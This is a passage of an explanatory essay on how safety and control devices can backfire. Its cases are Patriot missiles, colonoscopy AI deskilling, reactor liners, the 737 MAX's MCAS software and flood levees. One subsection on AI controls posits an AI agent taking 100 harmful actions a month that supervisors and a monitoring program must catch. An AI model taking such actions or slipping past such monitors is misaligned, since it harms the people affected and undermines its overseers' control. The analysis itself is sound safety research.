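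One of their cases is the American Patriot system. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at radar sites, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down an American Navy fighter and killed its pilot.

Practice would help these operators only up to a point. A pilot who has kept up her skills can fly an aircraft whose computers have failed, but a soldier has to rely on the system's sensors to identify an aircraft beyond the horizon. If the sensors are wrong, the soldier's skill does little to help her correct the error.

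Like the operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, these soldiers may approve every shot without having much control. It is harder to infer that automation has reduced control over air defence, because Bode and Watts draw heavily on accidents, which can't show how often operators correctly overruled a system or how many mistakes soldiers would have made with less automation. Without automation, soldiers might also have had no defence against a fast missile.

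### Colonoscopy with the AI on

Research in medicine comes closer to measuring people's skill before and after they start using a device. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which could become cancers. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen.

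Whether AI helps doctors find more adenomas is a separate question from whether doctors who are used to it find fewer without it. The evidence that it helps is fairly good, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers 17,604 colonoscopies, the rate was 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. The difference came mainly from very small adenomas. Doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, about equally often with and without AI.

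The benefit of AI may also depend on the doctor's experience. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is a rougher measure than the adenoma rate. With AI, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among doctors who had done no more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. It did not rise among the more experienced doctors.

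### Colonoscopy with the AI off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors performed without AI. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date, so the same 19 doctors used it on some days and not on others. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

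In the three months before the AI arrived, these doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients (22.4%) they examined without AI. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to get used to AI or carry on without it, so other changes that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the comparison rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each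 inspection took.

Adenomas are more common in men and in older people, and the later patients included more men but were slightly younger. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The patients could still have differed in other ways, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The drop was largest at the centres that started with the highest rates, and rates that are unusually high partly by luck tend to fall anyway. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

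The results of colonoscopies done with AI don't show whether the doctors lost skill. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with it and 22.4% of those they examined without it, compared with 28.4% of patients before its introduction. The doctors might have become worse at finding adenomas, with AI making up for only part of the loss, or the later patients might have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both rates.

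If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they probably didn't forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI. The drop would then be more like the pilots' wandering minds than the plant operator's clumsy adjustments, and it might be easier to reverse.

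### Attempts to check the Polish result

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, reached a more reassuring conclusion. The researchers put AI systems in half of the endoscopy rooms at one centre and followed detection for three years. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them with AI, after matching the patients in the two groups. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved even without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

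*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, welcomes the result but notes that it came from a single centre and that developers of the AI system took part in the research. (The editorial also says that the Polish drop was largest among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, since all 19 were experienced.) Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some harm from the AI.

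Their own Norwegian trial found no lasting harm either. The less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they used the AI and 36.3% after the researchers took it away. For the experienced doctors, the share went from 28.3% to 27.2%. Neither change was statistically significant.

These results are compatible with the Polish ones. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Attention could drop while doctors regularly use AI and recover once they stop. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from about 28% to 23%.

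The Japanese study is the more direct challenge, because its AI stayed in use throughout. As of late 2026, the Polish drop seems to be a serious warning that no other researchers have confirmed. A randomised trial, which Budzyń and colleagues ask for, could settle the question.

If the drop is real, it also affects the evidence on detection with AI. Most trials compare colonoscopies with AI to colonoscopies without it from the same period. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in those trials may have done unusually badly without AI because they had got used to having it. If the whole 8.1-point advantage were measured against a detection rate that had already fallen by 6.0 points, AI would add only 2.1 points to the original rate. A clinic would then have to use AI in about three-quarters of its colonoscopies to match its original rate, because its rate without AI would be 6.0 points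 lower than before. This is the most pessimistic way to combine the two figures, and the Japanese results suggest that it is too pessimistic.

### Flying has become much safer

Defenders of automation can accept all of this and still say that automation has made many activities safer overall. Airline flying is their best example. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about a fortieth of the earlier risk. Pilots came to rely far more on automation over the same decades.

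Automation can also help in an emergency. Bainbridge cites research in which people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a simulated cockpit, where the task was more complex. In another study, pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft itself reported planning further ahead when they had an autopilot, presumably because it left them free to think.

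Automation doesn't account for all of the improvement in airline safety. Engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and crew training also got better, and we can't rerun those decades without autopilots to isolate their effect. Still, it's hard to believe that airlines would be safer if pilots steered by hand for ten hours at a time. In the invented example of the plant, the device had to make failures 3.4 times rarer to compensate for a less capable operator, and cockpit automation may well have reduced failures by more than that.

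So the defenders are probably right that there is no control paradox in airline flying as a whole, if control means getting the aircraft to its destination safely. But the loss of skill can still do harm. The 228 people on flight 447 might have survived if their pilots had had the same automation and more practice at flying without it. Nor can a hospital or an army judge from aviation's record whether its own device does more good than harm. That depends on how often people have to manage without the device and how badly they then do, as with the speed controller that improved routine driving but not emergencies.

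### Keeping people in practice

The obvious remedy is for operators to practise without the device. Bainbridge suggests letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If that isn't possible, they need a simulator. A crude one is enough to teach them how the plant behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. She thinks the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience on the job.

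Direct trials of this remedy are scarce. To test it properly, researchers would have to assign some operators at random to regular practice without the device, then confront all of them with an unexpected failure. The available evidence is less direct and not very encouraging:

- Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots said that they at least sometimes turned the autopilot off to keep their skills sharp, but left the flight director on. Casner and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since the flight director still tells the pilot what to do.
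- Seven of the 16 said that they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training. They handled the instrument faults no better than the others, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar ones.
- The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived. If it did cause the drop, then frequent work without the device was not enough to prevent it.

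These cases suggest that the kind of practice matters. They can't show that practice is useless, because none of these people practised as part of an experiment. The BEA criticised simulator sessions in which pilots know roughly which failure is coming, because such sessions leave out the surprise. It recommended regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude, and training scenarios that startle the crew. Bainbridge points out that no simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators have to learn general strategies for finding out what is wrong.

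Practice on the job can also put patients at risk. If AI helps a doctor find adenomas, she is more likely to miss one when she examines a patient without it to keep up her skills. The benefits of that practice go to other patients later. This is a reason to use simulators where they are good enough.

Another approach is to make operators watch the device more closely. Casner and colleagues recommend studying this, but they aren't sure that people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails. Bainbridge expects that operators would stop trusting the device if artificial failures were staged to keep them alert.

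It may be better to ask less of the operator. Where stopping the plant is safe and costs little, Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If a reliable response is impossible and the possible damage is unacceptable, she thinks the plant should not be built. In slower emergencies, a few thoroughly practised actions can give the operator time to think. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, rather than keep running in a way that hides the problem.

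Designers can also leave the work with the person and have the computer check it, so that she stays in practice and knows what is going on. AI for colonoscopy already works somewhat like this, because the doctor steers the camera and looks for growths herself while the system marks what she might miss. If the Polish result holds up, even this arrangement can make people look less carefully.

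## How control devices add failures of their own

Even a well-practised, attentive operator can lose control if the device itself malfunctions. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched up by itself and set off its stall warnings. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that an accelerometer, which measures changes in motion, had failed. It had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a broken accelerometer would put out zero volts. This one put out a high voltage, which misled the flight computer.

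Every control device is one more part that can break. It may also affect other parts in ways nobody planned. If it can act without a person's approval, a false reading can do a lot of damage.

### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, describes systems by two properties:

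- *Interactive complexity* is the tendency of parts to affect one another in ways that the designers didn't expect and the operators can't see or understand in time.
- *Tight coupling* means that processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so people can't pause them, isolate a fault or improvise a substitute.

Perrow gives the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* as one example of how parts of a system can interact unexpectedly. The tanker scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and then past a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Nobody had designed the tank and the engine room to affect each other, and the crew had no way of knowing that they did.

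Perrow thinks that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine and spread before anyone understands them. He calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

After an accident, people usually add another alarm, valve or backup, which means more parts and more connections. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who worried about faults that disable several components at once. Engineers had mainly tried to prevent these faults by adding components, and Hagen thought the added complexity was a main source of them.

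The theory is difficult to test. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, counts an accident as normal only if everyone involved tried very hard to be safe. He therefore excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blames on management. Yet the publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* uses Chernobyl to illustrate how precautions can backfire, because tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. Investigators can find some negligence in almost any organisation, so whether an accident counts as normal depends largely on who classifies it. Even if accidents are inevitable in some systems, we would still not know whether a particular safeguard makes them more or less likely.

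### The safety liner that blocked a reactor's cooling

The Enrico Fermi reactor in Michigan used liquid sodium to carry heat away from its core. Late in the project, engineers worried that if the core melted, fuel would collect at the bottom of the vessel, where the nuclear chain reaction might restart. They installed cone-shaped guides to spread the molten fuel and covered them with thin liners of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

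Two of the six liners came loose, and the flowing sodium carried them up against the underside of the core. According to *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013), they blocked about 97% of the flow through two fuel assemblies. On 5 October 1966 both assemblies overheated, and roughly 40% of one and 25% of the other melted.

There had been warnings. The sodium leaving some assemblies was 20 to 25% hotter than elsewhere in June, and 40 to 47% hotter in August. Workers moved some of the fuel to other positions, partly to check whether the thermometers were faulty, and then restarted the reactor. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, argues that the designers could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a liner broke loose.

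The guides were meant to limit the damage from a meltdown, but they caused a partial one. This was probably not a control paradox, because a control paradox requires a real gain in control. Engineers later concluded that the complete loss of cooling flow they had feared was impossible. The guides therefore served no useful safety purpose, and the engineers removed them without any loss of control.

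### When another safeguard makes things worse

Engineers call a part redundant if a backup can do its work. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine with redundant parts could be more reliable than the parts themselves. If a part and its backup each fail with probability 0.0001, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.0001², or one in a hundred million. Downer points out that engineers can use this multiplication to claim reliability they could never confirm in a laboratory.

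But failures are often not independent. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, and they restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the ash. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of an Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software had produced a number too large for it to handle. An identical backup computer shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. Engineers can reduce this problem by building the backup differently, though experiments suggest that this helps less than it would if the failures were fully independent.

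A shared cause limits how much good a backup can do, but it doesn't make the backup harmful. For that, the backup has to bring in a danger of its own. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article, that this can happen when officials put more guards at nuclear plants, as many Americans wanted after the attacks of September 11. In the passages quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan describes three ways in which extra protection can backfire:

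- The addition can cause a fault that disables everything else.
- People can become less careful because they expect somebody else to deal with any problem.
- People can take more risks because they feel protected.

The danger of a fault that disables everything is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a chemical plant needs at least one working safeguard. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and also has a 0.005 chance of disabling the whole plant, for example by catching fire. The plant survives if at least one safeguard works and none disables the plant, so with *n* safeguards the total risk is 1 − (1 − 0.1ⁿ) × 0.995ⁿ.

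| Safeguards | Chance that all fail | Chance that at least one brings down the plant | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | about 10.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The fourth safeguard makes the plant less safe than it was with three, though still much safer than with one. It adds about half a percentage point of new risk and can remove at most a tenth of a point of the old risk. In general, if a plant already has *n* safeguards that each fail with probability *p*, another one helps only if its chance of bringing down the plant is less than about *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*), the chance that all the others fail and the new one works. For a fourth safeguard here, that limit is 0.0009, so a safeguard's chance of bringing down the plant would have to be less than a fifth of what it is now to justify adding it.

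Downer makes the same point with a hypothetical aircraft that can fly on a single engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% per flight with two engines and 3.9% with four. Boeing used a similar argument, with far more reliable engines, to defend giving the 777 only two.

Backups also need a mechanism that detects a failure and switches over to them. If this mechanism had its own backup, another mechanism would have to manage that backup, and so on without end. Downer notes that at some point, one part simply has to work.

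Sagan's other two ways depend on how people behave, so they are harder to quantify. In one of his illustrations, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Two guards work best, with a combined effectiveness of 84%, while six guards have an effectiveness of zero.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that there is no public data on how strong this effect is, and that the result depends heavily on the strength assumed. If each new guard instead reduces everybody's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force is most effective with five guards, at about 92%, and never becomes useless. With a reduction of 5%, the force's effectiveness approaches 100%. More guards might even make each one more effective, because people who expect to lose a fight may run away. Bunn suggests using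 mock attacks to find out. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, goes further and considers redundancy of little relevance to the question.

Sagan uses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, as an example of people taking a greater risk because they trust a backup. A joint in one of its booster rockets had two rubber seals. On the cold night before the launch, managers at the company that made the boosters wanted to postpone it, but they changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second seal, which the cold had stiffened along with the first. Historians disagree about whether misplaced trust was the main cause of the disaster, and Sagan was arguing against well-known accounts that attribute it to pressure to launch or NASA's rules for accepting risk.

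### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs. Official reports from Indonesia, Ethiopia and the United States all give a central role to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, software that could lower the aircraft's nose.

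The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. When the nose is already high, the engine housings produce extra lift that tends to raise it further, so the pilot doesn't have to pull as hard on the controls. Safety rules don't allow the pull to get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. MCAS restored the required feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It worked only when the autopilot was off and the pilot was flying by hand, although Wise's *Why Do Boeing 777 Engines Keep Exploding?* blames the plane's "autopilot" in a passing mention of the crashes.

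MCAS had a commercial purpose too. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, Boeing was determined to let pilots of older 737s switch to the MAX without simulator training, which airlines would have had to pay for.

Boeing first intended MCAS only for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, and only when the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle and the aircraft was experiencing unusually strong g-forces. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The new version could move it by 2.5 degrees at a time and no longer checked the g-forces. The aircraft had two sensors for the wings' angle to the air, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight, so a single false reading could now set off a much larger movement.

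MCAS could also push the nose down repeatedly, for up to about ten seconds each time. The pilot could interrupt it with a switch on the control wheel, but it would start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the sensor still showed a steep angle. A faulty sensor might keep showing a steep angle for the rest of the flight.

The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a second-hand replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated by about 21 degrees. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the sea less than 12 minutes after take-off.

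On the Ethiopian flight, the left-hand sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees just after take-off, while the other sensor showed about 15. The crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as Boeing had advised airlines to do after the first crash. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the wheel was too hard to turn. They seem to have switched the power on again, after which MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

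The official reports give several reasons why the crews could not recover:

- The Lion Air pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).
- The false reading also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS without any of these distractions.
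- Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten, and judged the outcome catastrophic.
- An alert that should have told pilots that the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most MAX aircraft.

Recovery was possible. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. American and French investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew of flight 302, who had left the engines at take-off power. Better flying might have saved that flight, but MCAS created the emergency by acting on a false reading.

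The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares the two sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can move the stabiliser only so far that pilots can still hold the nose up by pulling on the controls. Boeing also repaired the alert, and pilots now have to train for these failures in a simulator.

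### Control paradox or bad design?

MCAS meets several conditions of a control paradox rather well. Boeing adopted it at least partly to give pilots better control near a stall, but it almost certainly made a loss of control more likely. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected MCAS might cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. European regulators later tested the aircraft without MCAS and found that it was stable and did not tend to pitch up. MCAS moved the stabiliser without waiting for the pilot, which was the only way it could help and also the reason it could crash the aircraft when the sensor was wrong.

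A device like this can do more harm than good even if it and its sensor are very reliable. In a made-up example, the device prevents a loss of control on one flight in 100 million. Its sensor gives a seriously false reading on one flight in a million, and crews fail to recover from one in ten of these. The device then causes a loss of control on one flight in 10 million, ten times as often as it prevents one. This happens because false readings are much more common than the emergency, which designers can easily overlook when they concentrate on the emergency they want to prevent.

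A control paradox is more than a defect if removing the added risk means giving up much of the gain. MCAS can be called bad design because Boeing could have avoided the danger while giving up very little. The repaired MCAS still provides the required feel whenever the sensors agree, and the aircraft flies safely when they don't. Boeing could have known this before the crashes, because a version of MCAS on its KC-46 military tanker already used two sensors.

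It is also unclear whether the same people gained and lost control. Boeing chose MCAS, the airlines bought it as part of the aircraft, and the pilots, many of whom had never heard of it, lost control of the pitch to it. Treating them all as a single controller that wants aircraft to go where their crews point them is generous to Boeing, which did not tell pilots about the software.

On balance, MCAS seems better described as a badly designed device, because fixing it required giving up so little. But a control paradox can easily arise with this kind of device. If the MAX had been unflyable without MCAS, switching MCAS off after a sensor fault would also have been dangerous, and Boeing would have faced a much harder choice.

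### Does adding controls to AI weaken control?

The claim in *Human-controllable AI* that technical controls can weaken people's control over AI, by adding complexity, is much like Hagen's argument about reactors. The paper describes the problem at three levels:

1. *The single system.* Even its developers can't fully explain how a deep-learning model reaches a decision, so people add tools to monitor and explain it. These tools may be just as opaque, and a regulator then has to judge the model and the tools together. Different tools may also give contradictory explanations.
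2. *The network.* The decisions of connected AI systems can undo the control that people have over one of them.
3. *Change over time.* The paper's example is an online shop whose AI changes its pricing strategy every hour. Managers who check it once a day find out about up to 24 changes when it is too late to stop them.

Only the problem with the single system could be a control paradox, because giving up the daily check wouldn't give the shop's managers any more control over prices.

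The paper argues for all this and cites other work at each level, but it reports no experiment and no comparison of an AI with and without added controls. It doesn't name the shop or give figures for what went wrong there. Other cases in the paper point in the opposite direction. Tesla added a camera to check whether drivers using its Autopilot are watching the road, and a cancer hospital had several specialists review the treatment advice of IBM's Watson system. Both additions increased complexity, but the paper presents them as improvements in human control. It gives no accident or treatment figures for either, so these cases don't settle the question.

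The complexity of an added tool could make control worse, but only if it makes people miss or cause more errors than the tool catches. Suppose an AI agent takes 100 harmful actions in a month, and the people supervising it stop 40 of them. Their employer then adds a monitoring program that catches 80. The supervisors come to rely on the program and stop only 2 of the remaining 20. Nobody fully understands the program, and the supervisors are much less careful than before, but the number of harmful actions that get through has fallen from 60 to 18.

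With supervisors this careless, the program would weaken control if it caught fewer than about a third of the harmful actions. It could also weaken control by causing harm itself, for instance by mistaking an urgent repair for an attack and blocking it. An employer could measure both effects by giving the same AI the same tasks with and without the program and planting some harmful actions for the supervisors to find.

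### What decides whether a safeguard helps

Accident reports are a poor guide to whether safeguards help in general, because investigators write about the liner that blocked a reactor's cooling but not about the backup pump that starts as it should. Aircraft have backups for almost every critical system, and the great improvement in airline safety would be hard to explain if backups usually did more harm than good.

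Perrow thinks better organisation and technical improvements made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, and he doesn't claim that control devices always add failures. *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that the engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same kind of accident as Perrow but is more confident about preventing it.

Safety measures don't have to add complexity. Perrow describes DuPont's nineteenth-century gunpowder works on the Brandywine river in Delaware, where the buildings had deliberately flimsy walls on the side facing the water. These walls needed no sensors and had almost no way to activate by mistake. When a building exploded, as they often did, the blast went out over the river and spared the neighbouring sheds.

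For safeguards that do add parts, four conditions largely decide the matter:

- **How much risk is left to remove.** A second brake circuit in a car can prevent many accidents. A fifth would have almost nothing left to prevent, but it could still leak.
- **Whether the safeguard fails for the same reasons as the thing it protects.** According to Risktec's *2020 Vision*, the British nuclear regulator now requires reactors to have completely separate systems for control and protection, so that a fault in one does not disable the other.
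- **How much damage it can do when it is wrong.** A smoke alarm that goes off by mistake wakes people up, but a sprinkler that does so can ruin a library. Designers can limit the damage by restricting what the device can do, as Boeing eventually did, or by containing its failures, as aircraft makers do when they put engines in casings that can stop a broken fan blade.
- **Whether people can notice the failure and overrule the device in time.** This depends on their training and attention, but also on whether anyone has told them that the device exists.

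A control device can be acceptable despite a weakness in one respect if it is strong in the others. An airbag can injure people and they can't overrule it, but it addresses a large risk and seldom goes off by mistake. The original MCAS addressed a very small risk, depended on a single sensor and could overpower the pilots.

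## How protection lets larger dangers build up

A levee is a bank or wall that keeps a river off the land beside it. The dry land attracts houses and shops, so floods become rarer but destroy more when they come. The 737 MAX's sensors malfunctioned, but a levee can leave a town facing more flood damage than before even when it holds back every flood it was designed to hold.

### Building behind the levee

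Suppose a river floods the low ground of a town once every 20 years on average, and each flood destroys everything there. If the property on that ground is worth 1, the expected yearly loss is 1/20 × 1 = 0.05. The town then builds a levee, which cuts the yearly chance of a flood to 1 in 100. With the same property behind the levee, the expected loss falls to 0.01. But people now want to build there, and over the years the property grows eightfold in value. The expected loss is then 1/100 × 8 = 0.08, which is 60% more than before the levee.

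Because this levee makes floods five times rarer, the expected loss rises only if the value of the exposed property grows more than fivefold. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, and only the building that the levee causes counts against it. If the property would have doubled in value without a levee, the expected loss would now be 0.10, and the levee has reduced it to 0.08.

Researchers usually trace the idea to the American geographer Gilbert White. *Human Adjustment to Floods* (White, 1945) called floods "acts of God" but flood losses "largely acts of man". Under laws passed in 1936 and 1938, the federal government paid at least half the cost of protective works. White thought this drew people onto flood plains that might otherwise have stayed almost empty. Public relief had a similar effect, because it helped people who had settled there needlessly as much as those who had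 good reason to be there. He also noted that a flood that overtops a levee does the maximum damage, whereas a reservoir still prevents part of the damage from a flood that exceeds its capacity.

White was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He said, on what he called "meager evidence", that flood works might increase average yearly losses without accompanying measures on land use. He was referring to reservoirs and channel improvements, not levees. He still considered flood protection the most reliable way to reduce losses. One of his examples of a wise adjustment to floods was New Orleans, where people went about their business behind a levee while the river stood high above the streets.

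### New Orleans

After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government supported better levees for New Orleans. Beatley (2009), in *Planning for Coastal Resilience*, quotes the planner Raymond Burby on how officials justified the cost. Only 21% of the benefits needed to justify it came from protecting existing development, and the other 79% was to come from new development that the levees would make feasible. If the benefits were roughly proportional to property value, officials expected the levees to raise the value at risk to nearly five times its earlier level.

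They counted this as an advantage, and in a way it was, because people who build on a flood plain get homes and jobs. A higher expected flood loss shows that flood losses are harder to control, but not that these people are worse off overall. In *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, Burby (2006) wrote that the federal government greatly increased the potential for catastrophic damage by trying to make dangerous areas safer, which he called the safe development paradox.

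When Hurricane Katrina arrived on 29 August 2005, storm surges breached the levees and flooded 80% of New Orleans, according to Nelson, Ehrenfeucht and Laska. The water flooded more than 100,000 residential buildings. It was 10 to 15 feet deep in some places and stayed for up to six weeks in many areas.

New Orleans, however, is only partly an example of the levee effect. Katrina had turned 30 miles to the east and weakened to Category 3 just before it reached land, and *Urban Lessons from Katrina* (2017) points out that the levees and floodwalls were supposed to withstand such a storm. Their failure let the water in, and Burby's argument helps explain why so many homes had been built in the area that flooded.

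### How much building do levees attract?

In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues combined a national database of American levees with decades of land-cover maps. After a levee was built, urban land on the protected flood plain expanded 62% faster than before. But urban expansion in the surrounding county also sped up, by 29%, so the levee can't explain all of the increase. Relative to the county, urban expansion on the flood plain sped up by about a quarter (1.62/1.29 = 1.26).

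Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared areas that got a new levee with areas that had none. They estimate that levees increased the rate of new housing development by more than 50%, an effect that weakened over time but lasted for decades.

These effects are large, but much too small to produce the result in the invented town. Suppose a levee increases the rate of building by half. The flood plain will never have more than 1.5 times as much property as it would have had without the levee. If the levee also makes floods five times rarer, the expected loss is less than 30% of what it would have been. Georgic and Klaiber conclude only that extra building may partly offset the reduction in risk.

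Losses can rise in some places even if they don't rise on average. Almost nobody would build on an undrained swamp, so a levee there may be the reason for nearly everything later built behind it. A weak levee is also more likely to increase losses. If it reduced the chance of flooding only from 1 in 20 to 1 in 25, a 50% increase in the property behind it would raise the expected loss.

Some research finds little or no levee effect. Ding and colleagues report that the effect weakened and then reversed in the United States from the late 1970s, which they attribute to laws restricting building on flood plains. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, an account of the same project, shows counties where urban growth slowed after levee construction. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they measured urban expansion, not flood risk.

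In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) followed American neighbourhoods for up to eight decades after the 1936 act. House prices behind the levees rose relative to those in nearby unprotected areas. The estimated effect on population density was positive or negative depending on how they set up the analysis.

Levees can attract people even without giving them a false sense of safety. Ouazad and Kahn begin with an argument for this by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A government might prefer that nobody lived on a certain flood plain, but once enough people do, protecting them is worth the money. People know this, so they build there and wait for the levee. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a government that can't commit itself in advance builds a much larger levee system than one that can, and three to four times as many people move onto the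 flood plain.

Even a line on a map may have a similar effect. American flood maps mark the land with at least a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year. According to *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, 6% of the land inside the line was developed in 2019, compared with 15% of the land up to 250 metres outside it. But only 4% of the land more than 2 kilometres away was developed, and many towns grew up beside rivers long before the maps existed, so the pattern alone can't show how much building the line attracted.

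Protection may also make people less prepared. The Jamuna River in Bangladesh has had a levee on only one bank since the 1960s, and only parts of it have been maintained. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* compared two urban and two rural areas along the river. It found that population density had grown more where protection was better, and that death rates in the 2017 floods were higher there. Because death rates already account for population, the number of people living in each area does not by itself explain the difference. But four areas and one flood season are not much evidence, and the areas may have differed in other ways.

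*When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito, 2026) reviews 56 case studies of the levee effect and the safe development paradox. It classes 69.6% of them as conclusive evidence for one of these effects, while 5.4% reported that the effect was absent or had been reduced. However, 42.9% of the studies only counted people or buildings in the protected area. Fusinato and colleagues argue that such counts can neither confirm nor refute the effect, because residents may have prepared for floods in other ways. Householders below a dam in Brisbane, for example, kept taking precautions because they remembered earlier disasters. The studies also can't be used to estimate how often levees in general backfire, since researchers mostly chose places where they had reason to look for the problem.

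### Putting out small fires

Fire danger in a forest can grow even if no one moves in. Fires consume dead wood and undergrowth. If firefighters put out every fire they can, this fuel accumulates, and later fires burn more intensely and are harder to stop. Fire researchers call this the fire suppression paradox.

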